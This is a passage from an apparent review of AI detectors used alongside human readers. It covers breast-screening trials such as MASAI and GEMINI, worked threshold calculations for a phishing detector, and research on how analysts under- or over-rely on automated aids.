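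The main question was whether this saving led to more cancers going undetected at screening. The researchers counted interval cancers, which are those that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) presents these results alongside an earlier analysis of cancers found at screening.

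| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Detection rate (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-positive rate (100% minus specificity) | 1.5% | 1.5% |

In the MASAI trial, the rate of interval cancers in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept AI-supported reading as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase. The result narrowly met that criterion, but it did not show that interval cancers fell.

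The researchers acknowledged that the study "was not powered to show superiority", as quoted by Hall (2026) in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*. Several announcements were less careful. AusDoc credited AI with a 12% cut in its headline, and Lund University promised fewer missed cancers in its own, although the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48). Those counts are encouraging, but the researchers presented them only as a description.

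The rise in the detection rate, from 73.8% to 80.5%, is statistically firmer (p = 0.031), but it doesn't come only from fewer interval cancers. The rate is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it also rises when screening finds more. If the AI group had had the control group's 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, its detection rate would still have been about 78%. Two randomised groups of this size should contain about the same number of cancers, yet by the end of the follow-up, doctors had found about 8.0 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.8 in the control group. If this gap isn't due to chance, the cancers not yet found in the control group may turn up at a later screening, or they may grow so slowly that they never cause harm. Early detection may save lives in the first case but leads to needless treatment in the second. Sánchez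 points out that MASAI measured neither deaths from breast cancer nor this kind of overdiagnosis.

### What MASAI cannot separate

The software both sorted and marked the mammograms, so the trial cannot show how much each role contributed. But no woman in the AI group had more readings than she would have had in the control group, and most had fewer. Radiologists cannot find more cancers simply by doing fewer readings, so the increase from 5.0 to 6.4 must come from the marks, from a change in how radiologists read, or from chance.

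Radiologists may well read differently when they know a batch contains many cancers. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists read old mammograms from 379 women with cancer and 379 healthy women, without knowing the proportions. The original screening radiologists had found 61% of these cancers and recalled 2% of the healthy women. The study's radiologists, reading without AI, found 81% of the cancers and would have recalled 33% of the healthy women. The researchers suggest that the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was in the set and became more willing to flag cases.

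Six weeks later the same radiologists read the images again, this time with AI scores and marks. They found 75% of the cancers and would have recalled 14% of the healthy women. The software's threshold suited ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists' decisions moved closer to it. Sorting and marking can therefore shift radiologists' decisions in opposite directions. The size of both shifts may be specific to this study, because half of the women had cancer and the radiologists had no earlier images for comparison. Still, a hospital that copied only MASAI's sorting or only its marks could not count on getting MASAI's results.

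### The older software that only marked images

American radiologists had tried marks alone decades earlier, with computer-aided detection (CAD). *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* reports that regulators approved CAD for mammography in 1998, public insurance covered it by 2002, and radiologists used it for 74% of mammograms in 2008.

In 2007, Fenton and colleagues published an observational study of community screening centres between 1998 and 2002, which found that radiologists read mammograms less accurately overall with computer-aided detection (CAD) than without it. A 2011 follow-up found that CAD increased recalls without increasing the detection rate, and that the invasive tumours found with it were no smaller or less advanced. In 2015, Lehman and colleagues found that CAD did not improve accuracy on digital mammograms either.

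Marks alone failed in American clinics, while marks combined with sorting did well in Sweden. The difference could be due to the software, its role, or the comparison each study used.

*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, a 2003 study of software that has since changed, tested CAD on 120 sets of mammograms. CAD placed an average of 2.8 marks on each set and marked 82% of the sets from women without cancer. It marked the right place in only 16 of 31 cancers, although these were difficult cases that an earlier screening had missed. Nineteen radiologists then read the images with and without the marks. With the marks, they recognised cancer in 42% of readings instead of 32%, but also recalled 24% of the women without cancer instead of 17%. If the same shifts occurred in a population where 5 women in 1,000 have cancer, there would be about 140 extra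 false recalls for each extra cancer found.

Modern software in the same role does better. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from European breast-imaging specialists, cites an experiment in which AI support raised radiologists' detection rate from 83% to 86% and lowered their false-positive rate from 23% to 21%, with little change in reading time. The gain is small, but both kinds of error fell, whereas the older marks had mostly reduced one kind while increasing the other.

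Accuracy also limits which roles are possible. Software that marks 82% of healthy women's images leaves few women for a lighter review, so a clinic could not have used those marks to decide who needs only one reader. MASAI's 44% reduction in reading workload depended on a score accurate enough to put nine women in ten into the lower-risk group. That accuracy saved time because the score was used to decide who needed only one reader, whereas marking images would not have removed any readings.

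The comparison groups also differ. The American studies compared one radiologist reading with marks to one reading without them, while MASAI mostly compared one radiologist plus AI with two radiologists. Two radiologists are a harder standard to beat, so this difference does not make MASAI's cancer count look better. However, Swedish practice has a safeguard against false recalls that a radiologist reading alone lacks. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues describe how, when one radiologist flags a mammogram, two radiologists discuss it before anyone recalls the woman. That discussion can stop a misleading mark from causing a false recall.

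Better software is probably the main reason for the better results, because it improved readings even when the detector's role stayed the same. The evidence doesn't prove this, because Fenton's study was observational and MASAI was randomised, and they took place in different countries about twenty years apart.

### AI as a second or third reader

In the roles above, the radiologist knows what the software found, whereas a second reader is supposed to be independent. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second human reader with AI, using past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London screening centres. Twenty-two readers then settled the disagreements as they would at work.

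The number of human readings halved, but arbitrations increased. They rose 142%, from 891 to 2,158, at a centre that arbitrated only disagreements, but only 22% at a centre that already arbitrated every recall. False alerts in this role therefore add more work where arbitration is otherwise rare. Assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, overall reading time fell by about 40%.

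Accuracy after arbitration was about the same with AI as with two human readers, partly because the arbiters overruled 93 correct AI recalls. The software had found many cancers that the original screening had missed. Before arbitration, the human reader and the AI together had flagged 32% of the interval cancers, compared with 15% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 9% and 6%. Some of the decisions to overrule the AI were reasonable on the evidence shown, because the software had pointed to the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases in which experts had recorded the cancer's location. A second reader can improve on the existing process only if the arbiters sometimes side with it.

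A hospital can also keep both human readers and add AI as a third. de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) did this in Aberdeen in the GEMINI study, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. Two people read the mammograms of 10,889 women as usual, and a panel looked again whenever the software recommended a recall and they did not. Some of the researchers worked for the software's maker, although the analysis took place in a workspace separate from the company.

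The panel reviewed 1,345 such cases, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, so about one alert in 122 was true. But the panel settled 63% of the cases within 30 seconds, often by checking that an earlier mammogram looked the same. Even if every review had taken the longest time in its recorded band, the panel would have spent about 18 hours in total, or less than two hours per cancer found. The heavier burden fell on the 44 recalled women who turned out not to have cancer.

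GEMINI also estimated how the same software would have done in other roles, 17 arrangements in all. These are some of them, compared with ordinary double reading:

| Arrangement | Cancers found | Women recalled | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a third reader (done live) | 11 more | 11.3% more | 6% more |
| AI replaces the second reader if it and the first reader agree on either decision | 1 fewer | 5.8% fewer | 44% fewer |
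| AI replaces the second reader only if both see no need for a recall | Same | 12.2% fewer | 37% fewer |
| The previous arrangement plus AI as a third reader | 11 more | 0.8% fewer | Up to 31% fewer |

The last arrangement looks the best because it uses the time saved on clear cases to review doubtful ones again. But its saving shrinks from 31% with one person doing the extra review to 19% with three. The researchers also simulated every arrangement except the first, assuming that radiologists would read just as they had before. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' results make that assumption doubtful. When GEMINI appeared, the UK National Screening Committee still did not recommend AI for the national programme, according to the University of Glasgow's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*.

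### Automatic clearing

A double-reading programme can save more than half of its readings only if some mammograms have no human reader. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a Norwegian study of 30,724 past examinations in which radiologists would have read only those the AI rated as high-risk. Human reading would have fallen by about 70%, but 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found would have been missed. A more cautious threshold misses fewer cancers but saves less reading. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging* describes a study in which clearing the lowest-risk mammograms reduced the work by 17% and would have cleared 1% of the examinations with cancer.

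Both figures come from old images, and no radiologist actually skipped a reading because of the detector. MASAI is not evidence for using a detector to clear cases either, because a radiologist read every mammogram. Gommers told reporters that the trial "does not support replacing health-care professionals with AI", according to The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*.

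Cost calculations can still support using the detector to clear cases. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* modelled 100,000 British women invited to screening from the age of 50. Adding AI to two human readers gave the largest health gain per woman but cost too much for that gain. Replacing one reader was cost-effective, and replacing both was the most cost-effective option. The researchers warned that the gains in accuracy behind this result are small and might shrink in routine use.

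Eye screening has gone further. Sánchez describes a trial in which a system checked 900 people with diabetes for retinal damage, with no specialist reviewing its output. It found 87.2% of the cases and had a false-positive rate of 9.3%, which met the targets agreed with American regulators. Whether missing an eighth of the cases is acceptable depends on what care patients would otherwise receive. A patient who would otherwise have no eye examination has much less to lose from automatic clearing than a woman whose scans would otherwise be read by two radiologists.

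### Which conditions favour each role

Ranking suits teams that can't finish their queue, or whose cases get worse with waiting. A team that clears its queue every day gains little from a better order, unless it also spends less time on low-scoring cases, as the MASAI trial did. Ranking also needs a graded score, because a detector that outputs only yes or no, and flags most cases, leaves the analyst with almost the same queue.

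Marking makes sense when a person has to look at every case anyway and the target is easy to overlook but quick to judge once seen. Colonoscopy fits well, because the doctor is already looking at the bowel wall when the software points to a growth. In a trial of 685 patients that Sánchez cites, live marks raised the share of patients found to have a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. Most of the extra growths were small, and the trial didn't measure whether fewer patients later developed cancer. Marks work badly if the detector puts several on every harmless case. They can also sway the analyst, so a later section discusses when to show them.

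A detector is most useful as a second reader where an organisation already pays two people to judge each case, because it can replace one of them. Where one person works alone, it saves no labour and adds disagreements that somebody has to settle. That may still be worthwhile if each disagreement takes half a minute to settle, as most did in Aberdeen. The detector should also make different mistakes from the human reader, because it adds nothing if it misses the same cases.

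Automatic clearing has the strictest requirements. The chance that a cleared case is real has to be below the break-even probability, and the organisation has to be able to tolerate the misses. It also needs a way to notice if the detector gets worse. Spot checks are a weak way to do this, because if the email team opened 100 cleared emails a week, it would find a malicious one only about once every 18 weeks. A phishing trial described in a later section gives another argument for clearing, based on how people treat emails that a detector has not flagged.

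Whatever its role, the detector will be unable to handle some cases. The software in GEMINI could not read about 10% of the mammograms sent to it, and Warren and colleagues' saving in human readings fell from 50% to 46% once they counted the women whose images the AI could not handle. Those cases still need the old procedure and enough people to carry it out.

The right role can change even if the detector doesn't. At the original prices, the email team should let its detector clear the unflagged emails. If stopping an attack were worth $100,000, reviewing those emails would more than break even, so the team should use the detector to rank the emails and hire enough analysts to read them all.

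## Setting the alert threshold and working out how far to follow it

In every calculation so far, the email detector flagged 1,040 emails a week because the team never moved its threshold. But the detector scores every email, so the team can flag more or fewer without changing the software. The best threshold depends on the prices in the earlier sections and on the person who reads the alerts. That person must then decide how far an alert, or the lack of one, should change their own judgement of an email.

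### The ROC curve and d′

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-off a detector offers at each threshold, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis. The curve runs from the bottom left, where the detector flags nothing and both rates are zero, to the top right, where it flags everything and both rates are 100%. Flagging at random gives a straight diagonal between these corners, and the better a detector is, the further its curve bows towards the top left.

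The index d′, the distance between the average scores of real and harmless cases, measures how far the curve bows. It can be calculated from a single point:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-positive rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. The email detector's d′ is therefore 2.56. If the scores of malicious and harmless emails both follow bell curves with the same spread, d′ alone determines the whole ROC curve, and the team can work out what every other threshold would do. Real scores may not follow this pattern, so the team should check the results below against its own past emails before relying on them.

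### The best threshold for the email detector

Lowering the threshold slightly adds a few true alerts and many false ones. The slope of the ROC curve is the rise in the detection rate for each small rise in the false-positive rate. It is steep at the bottom left, where the detector flags only the most suspicious emails, and flattens towards the top right. The team should keep lowering the threshold until the next true alerts are worth no more than the false alerts that come with them. This happens where:

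slope = ((1 − base rate) ÷ base rate) × (cost of a false alert ÷ value of a true alert)

*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) gives the same rule with a separate value for each of the four possible outcomes. In the email example, there are 199 harmless emails for each malicious one, reviewing a false alert costs $15, and reviewing a true one gains $895. The best slope is therefore 199 × 15 ÷ 895, or 3.3.

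At the current threshold the slope is only 1, so the least suspicious emails that the detector flags are no more likely to be malicious than an email picked at random. The team loses about $10 on each of these emails it reviews, but the loss is easy to miss because the average alert is profitable.

For bell curves with equal spread, the threshold should be set at the midpoint between the two average scores plus ln(best slope) ÷ d′, where ln is the natural logarithm. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026) derive this formula for security alerts in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*. For the email detector, the threshold is 1.28 + 1.20 ÷ 2.56, or 1.75 standard deviations above the average score of harmless emails.

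| Threshold | Alerts a week | Malicious emails flagged | Alert precision | Chance that the weakest alert is real | Weekly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 3,119 | 49.0 | 1.6% | 0.07% | −$2,200 |
| Current | 1,040 | 45.0 | 4.3% | 0.5% | $25,350 |
| Best | 437 | 39.6 | 9.1% | 1.65% | $29,500 |
| High | 129 | 29.7 | 23% | 6.8% | $25,100 |
| Half of all alerts true | 37 | 18.3 | 50% | 24% | $16,100 |

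At the best threshold, the weakest alert has a 1.65% chance of being real, which is the break-even probability from the earlier section. The slope rule is therefore equivalent to flagging all emails above that probability and no others. Precision at this threshold is 9.1%, so about ten in eleven alerts are false even when the detector is perfectly tuned. A manager who insisted that half of all alerts be real would lose almost half the gain and let 32 of the 50 malicious emails through.

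Moving from the current threshold to the best one removes 603 alerts. About 5 of them are for malicious emails, but finding those 5 isn't worth handling all 603. Wrongful lockouts also fall from 20 a week to 8, so this team would lose nothing by adopting the limit of ten a week suggested earlier.

The team doesn't need to find the best threshold exactly, because any threshold that produces between about 130 and 1,040 alerts gains at least $25,000 a week. Moderate mistakes in the prices therefore do little harm. A large change in the base rate matters more. With only 18 malicious emails a week, the detector would no longer pay for itself at its current threshold, but it would gain about $8,300 a week at a suitably higher one. The threshold should be lower when stopping an attack is worth more. If it were worth $100,000, lowering the threshold until the detector flagged about 5,200 emails would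 be better than reading all 10,000 or only the 1,040 flagged now.

### Letting people choose the threshold

Many alarm systems let users adjust the threshold, and people do this imperfectly. In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues asked 72 engineering students to run a simulated quality check. The students set the threshold at which a signal marked a product as faulty, then decided whether to discard the product using only the signal. They all knew how common faults were and what each outcome was worth. One third also learned the signal's detection and false-positive rates. Another third learned its predictive values, which are how likely a product was to be faulty after each kind of signal.

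No group found the best threshold, but the students who saw predictive values came closest. A security team that lets its staff adjust a detector should therefore show them the alert precision at each setting. Botzer and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which users did nearly as well overall as an automatic setting, but moved the threshold in the wrong direction about 30% of the time.

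People also tend to set thresholds that are less extreme than the best one, a pattern psychologists call "sluggish beta". Rare events usually call for a high threshold, so people who search for them are likely to set it too low and get too many alerts. Calculating the threshold and then adjusting it for known problems is safer than choosing it by feel.

### When the team can't review every alert

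The team described earlier, which had time for only 500 reviews a week, gained about $12,200 by picking alerts at random. At the best threshold, it could review all 437 alerts and gain $29,500.

If the team has time for only 200 reviews, it should raise the threshold until the detector flags about 200 emails. Of these, 33 would be malicious, and the gain would be about $27,400. If the team left the threshold at 437 alerts and reviewed a random 200, it would gain about $13,500. An analyst who sees the scores and starts with the highest gets the full $27,400 at either threshold, because the first 200 emails are the same. A team with limited time therefore loses far more by ignoring the order of the alerts than by having too few reviewers.

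Aljumaily and colleagues treat limited capacity as a higher price for each review, raised until the number of emails worth reviewing matches the time available. With capacity for 200 reviews, the price is about $28 instead of $5, so the team should pay for extra reviews as long as each costs less than $28. This limit falls as the team adds reviewers, and reaches $5 at 437 reviews.

### What the analyst's mistakes do to the result

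When an analyst reviews only flagged emails, the team acts on a malicious email only if the detector flags it and the analyst recognises it, so the two detection rates multiply. At the current threshold, the detector flags 90% of malicious emails and the analyst recognises 90% of those, so together they catch 81%. The false-positive rates also multiply, and 10% × 2% is only 0.2%. Multiplying the rates is accurate only if the analyst finds flagged emails as easy to judge as any others, and they may be harder.

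Aljumaily and colleagues simulated an analyst double-checking alerts from a network with three detectors, any one of which could raise an alert. Each detector flagged 5% of harmless events, and together they flagged 14.3% of harmless events and 98.4% of attacks. Among the alerts reviewed, the simulated analyst recognised 90% of the real attacks and wrongly confirmed 5% of the false alerts. When the analyst reviewed 12% of the alerts, 12.6% of harmless events and 97.1% of attacks led to action. With full review, these shares fell to 0.7% and 88.5%.

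These figures come from a model with assumed inputs, and nobody has checked them against a real security team. They also depend on the rule that the system acts automatically on every alert the analyst doesn't review. Under that rule, an imperfect analyst can only remove detections. In the email example, the team leaves unreviewed emails alone, so more reviewing adds detections.

Even under the model's own rule, full review can be the better choice. The simulation assumed that 2% of events were attacks. Among 10,000 events, full review would miss about 17 more attacks than the 12% review but prevent about 1,170 wrongful actions. Leaving aside the effort of reviewing, it would be worthwhile unless one missed attack did more harm than 68 wrongful actions. Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that the best amount of review lies somewhere between none and all, but this does not follow from their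 equations. In the equations, both rates fall linearly as the reviewed share grows, so for any fixed weighting of the harms and the review effort, the best choice is to review either nothing or everything. Reviewing only some alerts makes sense if the analyst takes the most doubtful ones and the system acts on the clearest, but the simulation did not include that arrangement.

### The best threshold for the pair

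Manufacturers usually tune a detector before they know who will read its alerts. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, showed why this is a mistake. They modelled a person and an automated monitor as two noisy observers of the same process, such as a power plant, with partly overlapping information. Designers usually chose the threshold that gave the monitor alone the best balance of detections and false alarms, but in the model that threshold did not give the best results for the monitor and the person together. Designers could improve those results substantially by taking the person's workload into account.

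In the email example, suppose the team had no analyst and locked an account after every alert. Each false alert would cost $500 and each true one would gain $1,000. The best threshold would be so high that the detector flagged only 26 emails a week, 15 of them malicious, for a gain of about $10,000. If the team then hired an analyst but kept this threshold, the gain would rise only to $13,400. It would reach $29,500 only if the team also lowered the threshold until the detector flagged 437 emails a week, because an analyst can check weak alerts cheaply enough to make them worthwhile.

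Workload can justify a higher threshold. The calculation so far assumes that the analyst performs equally well with 26 alerts a week and with 437. If fatigue from reading 437 alerts lowered the recognition rate from 90% to below 85%, the team would gain more from the 200-alert threshold, provided the analyst still recognized 90% with the lighter load. A team can find the right threshold only by measuring how well its analysts work at different alert volumes.

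Designers can't assume that false alerts hurt human performance more than misses do, although earlier experiments had suggested this. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a doctoral thesis, tested the idea in a simulated baggage-screening task with an aid that was right 95% of the time. It varied the balance between false alerts and misses and found no sign that false alerts hurt performance more. That aid was very different from a detector whose alerts are wrong 95% of the time, however, so we can infer little from the result about analysts who face mostly false alerts.

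### How an ideal analyst uses an alert

Analysts who see every case, flagged or not, can combine their own evidence with the detector's. In 1985, Robinson and Sorkin described how an ideal analyst would do this, in what researchers call the contingent-criterion model. The ideal analyst needs less evidence of their own to call a case real after an alert, and more when there is no alert.

In the email example, locking an account without further checks is worthwhile when the chance that the email is malicious exceeds one in three, or odds of 1 to 2. Without a detector, the odds start at 1 to 199, so the analyst needs evidence that multiplies them by about 100. An alert at the current threshold multiplies the odds by 9, so the analyst's own evidence needs to multiply them only by 11. Silence from the detector divides the odds by 9, so the analyst's evidence then needs to multiply them by about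 900.

Now suppose the analyst notices something odd in an email, such as a payment request at an unusual hour, that is 50 times as common in malicious emails as in harmless ones. If the detector flagged the email, the chance that it is malicious is now 69%, and the analyst should lock the account. If the detector did not flag it, the chance is 2.7%, and the analyst should not. The analyst will miss some malicious emails because the detector did not flag them, but not locking the account was still the right decision on the evidence.

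Meyer and Kuchar work through a case in which the detector and the analyst each discriminate weakly, with a d′ of 1. Missing a real case is twice as bad as wrongly confirming a harmless one, and real and harmless cases are equally common. The table extends their example to analysts who follow the detector half as far or twice as far as they should, with a loss of 2 for each missed case and 1 for each wrongly confirmed one.

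| | No detector | Half the ideal adjustment | Ideal adjustment | Twice the ideal adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged real cases recognised | 88% | 92% | 97% | Over 99% |
| Unflagged real cases recognised | 88% | 72% | 57% | 26% |
| Flagged harmless cases wrongly confirmed | 58% | 66% | 79% | 95% |
| Unflagged harmless cases wrongly confirmed | 58% | 34% | 21% | 5% |
| All real cases recognised | 88% | 88% | 88% | 84% |
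| All harmless cases wrongly confirmed | 58% | 48% | 45% | 43% |
| Loss per 100 cases | 40.5 | 35.9 | 34.5 | 37.4 |

Over all cases, the ideal analyst finds as many real ones with the detector as without it, and wrongly confirms fewer false ones. But the analyst does worse on the cases the detector gets wrong, recognising only 57% of the real cases it missed, compared with 88% without a detector, and wrongly confirming more of its false alerts. Someone who looked only at the detector's mistakes would therefore wrongly conclude that it had made the analyst much worse.

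Comparing people with and without a detector, as Skitka did, can therefore show that the detector caused extra errors, but not always that those errors were irrational. The comparison is stronger evidence of irrationality when the other information is conclusive. For example, if a reliable gauge plainly shows a fault, it would be unreasonable to ignore it because an alarm didn't go off.

### The most that detector and analyst can achieve together

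Even an ideal combination adds less than might be expected. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best d′ that an analyst could reach with a detector that only says yes or no. They found that a simple formula closely matched their results:

best aided d′ = √(dU² + dA² − 0.3 × dU × dA)

Here dU is the d′ of the unaided analyst and dA is that of the aid. If both are 1.5, the best combined value is 1.96. If real and harmless cases are equally common, and misses and false alarms are equally bad, using the aid would raise accuracy from about 77% to 84%. The formula assumes that the detector's threshold is the best one for the analyst and detector together, as *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* points out. At any other threshold, the analyst's best result is lower.

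The gain is largest when analyst and detector are about equally good. An analyst with a d′ of 1 can reach about 1.3 with an equally good detector, but only 1.08 with one whose d′ is 0.5. When the detector's d′ is 2, the pair can reach 2.06, so the analyst adds almost nothing. The formula breaks down when the detector's d′ is less than 0.3 times the analyst's. It then gives a combined value below the analyst's own, although an ideal analyst could avoid this loss by ignoring the detector.

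All these figures assume that the analyst and the detector make independent mistakes. A real case that the detector misses must be no more likely than other real cases to look harmless to the analyst, and a harmless case that it flags must be no more likely than other harmless cases to look real. This assumption is often false because both examine the same email or X-ray. Meyer and Kuchar warn that overlapping information reduces the benefit, so the formula gives an upper limit. In the extreme case, a detector that only repeats the analyst's impression adds nothing, and an analyst who treats it as a second opinion will be too confident.

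Showing the analyst the detector's full score instead of a yes or no could raise the limit slightly, from 1.96 to 2.12 when both values are 1.5. Alerts with several levels of confidence are a compromise between the two. Swanson (2010), in *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems*, compared three such alerts with a yes-or-no alert in a visual search task. The graded alerts labeled doubtful cases "uncertain", so they gave firm answers less often, but those answers were right 90% to 96% of the time, compared with 84% for the yes-or-no alert. Every kind of alert helped people find targets. The graded ones seemed to help slightly more, but the difference was too small to be sure of.

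### Telling rational deference from automation bias

An ideal analyst also agrees with some wrong alerts, so counting those agreements is not enough to show automation bias. Meyer and Kuchar offer a better measure, which divides how far the analyst's standard of evidence moves between flagged and unflagged cases by how far it should move. A result of 1 means the analyst gives the detector the right weight. A higher value means too much weight, which is automation bias, and a lower value means too little.

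The ideal movement depends only on the detector. In the example above, an alert multiplies the odds that a case is real by 1.87, and silence multiplies them by 0.37. The ratio of these two figures is 5.1, so the ideal movement is the natural logarithm of 5.1, or 1.63. For the email detector, the figures are 9 and one ninth, so the ideal movement is the natural logarithm of 81, or 4.4.

The analyst's actual movement comes from test cases with known answers. For flagged cases and unflagged cases separately, the tester records the share of real cases that the analyst recognised and the share of harmless ones that the analyst wrongly confirmed. The analyst's standard of evidence is then:

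ln β = −½ × [z(real cases recognised)² − z(harmless cases wrongly confirmed)²]

The analyst in the "half" column of the table sets the standard of evidence at −0.91 for flagged cases and −0.10 for unflagged ones. That is a shift of about 0.82 when it should be 1.63, a ratio of 0.5. This analyst wrongly confirms two thirds of the false alerts and misses more than a quarter of the real cases that the detector didn't flag. Both error rates are higher than the same person's without a detector, even though the analyst trusts the detector too little.

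An analyst with a ratio of 1 follows the detector the right amount but may still do so on the wrong occasions. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance (2024)* compares people with a rational decision-maker who faces the same task, and divides their loss into two parts. One part comes from following the advice too often or too rarely, and the other comes from failing to tell when the advice deserves trust.

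Suppose the detector is right in 70% of its disagreements with an analyst. An analyst who always gave way would be right 70% of the time, but one who gave way in a random 70% of the disagreements would be right only 58% of the time. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid? (2013)* argues similarly that weighing a decision aid's advice case by case helps only if the user can recognise when the aid, or the user's own judgement, is likely to be wrong. Otherwise the user would do better to routinely accept the advice or routinely ignore it. Telling analysts to "use their judgement" about a detector is therefore useful only if they have some basis for that judgement, such as information the detector lacks.

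The test also has limits. An analyst whom a vendor has misled about the detector's precision may get a poor ratio despite weighing the detector sensibly given what they know. An analyst may also follow the detector to save effort, which can be sensible if they put the time to better use. The formula for ln β assumes that the analyst examines flagged and unflagged cases equally well, but Meyer and Kuchar mention an experiment suggesting that people may look more carefully after an alert. If they do, the team should compare how well the analyst separates real from harmless cases in each group, as well as how much evidence the analyst requires before calling a case real.

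### How far real users fall short

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, measured the gap in three experiments with more than 100 people. Participants judged whether a pattern of dots was mostly blue or mostly orange, with a true mixture of only about 52 to 48. In half of the main trials, an automated aid gave its answer first. Participants knew the aid was right 93% of the time, and they learned after every trial whether they had answered correctly.

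The aid raised participants' accuracy from about 84% to 90%, but copying it would have given them 93%. Their d′ with the aid was on average 0.69 below the ideal analyst's and 0.29 below that of the participant or the aid alone, whichever was better. They adjusted their standard of evidence in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have.

In two of the experiments, the aid also showed how strong its evidence was. Participants could have used this to decide when to defer to the aid, but they did no better than those who saw only its answer. Awarding points for correct answers made no clear difference either. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that people may have ignored the extra number to save mental effort.

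The experiments don't settle how participants made their decisions. A model in which people adjusted their standard of evidence too little fitted the data about as well as one in which they settled disagreements with the aid at random, each person deferring to it at a different fixed rate. Bartlett and McCarley found the first model more plausible, partly because it matches the "sluggish beta" pattern. The difference matters in practice because someone who adjusts too little will still overrule the aid mainly when their own evidence is strong, while someone who decides at random will overrule it just as often when their evidence is weak.

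McCarley (2020) reported that people combined their judgements with those of an equally good aid (d′ of 3) much less efficiently than pairs of people combined theirs, so difficulty in combining two opinions can't be the whole explanation.

People use an aid more nearly as they should when it is poor, because a poor aid deserves little weight anyway. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, people made almost optimal use of an aid that was right 60% of the time, though it did not improve their performance. Aids that were right 85% or 96% of the time did help them, but by much less than they could have. *Leaving money on the table (2025)* found the same pattern among 127 people, who fell furthest below the best possible result when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. They did not rely on the aid more in those conditions, even though they needed it most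 then.

The gap remains in more realistic tasks. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task (2021)* found that people fell even further short than in abstract tasks. In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues reanalysed five experiments in which people compared two faces with help from a recognition system, and found that they consistently did worse than the system alone.

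Practice can also make an aid look more useful than it is. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, a study of automated target recognition, participants were right 70% of the time in their first unaided block and 84% in their second. They were right 82% of the time with an aid set to raise many false alarms and 81% with one set to raise few. Compared with the first unaided block alone, either aid would seem to have improved accuracy, but participants improved at least as much without one.

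*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* reports that an aid improved detection by novices but not by certified screeners, who were already much better. The formula for the best aided d′ gives roughly this result when the user is far better than the aid, though the certified screeners may also have given the aid too little weight.

Experience alone may not correct the weight people give to an alarm. In *Two-detector signal detection analysis of learning to use alarms*, Meyer and Ballas (1997) gave people 500 trials with an alarm as sensitive as they were. Participants adjusted to the alarm's threshold within the first 100 trials, but after that they moved towards the best response slowly, and in some conditions not at all.

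In most of these experiments, people trusted good aids too little, whereas automation bias means trusting an aid too much. Both can occur because people seem to adjust too little to how good an aid is. Meyer and Kuchar conclude from earlier experiments that people give valid aids too little weight and worthless ones too much, and some participants kept responding to a warning light that had no connection with the state of the system. An analyst who treats every detector as moderately trustworthy will underuse the best ones and be misled by the worst.

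## How analysts misjudge the cases a detector flags

The email team's gain of $25,350 a week depends on the analyst recognising 90% of the malicious emails among the alerts and wrongly confirming only 2% of the false alerts. In experiments, people usually do worse. Some accept false alerts that they had the evidence to reject, which in the email example locks innocent colleagues out of their accounts. Others dismiss true alerts, so an attack gets through even though the detector flagged it.

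### Radiologists who follow a wrong suggestion

Mammography provides strong evidence that experts accept wrong output. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale from clearly benign to highly suspicious. Forty of the mammograms came with a suggested rating, and 12 of those suggestions were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

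The radiologists believed that an AI system had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had prepared them, so the errors may not resemble those of real software. A wrong rating also does not always mean a missed cancer, because adjacent ratings can lead to the same next step in the woman's care. In a review that appraises the experiment, Sánchez treats results from simulated reading sessions as grounds for a hypothesis rather than as proof.

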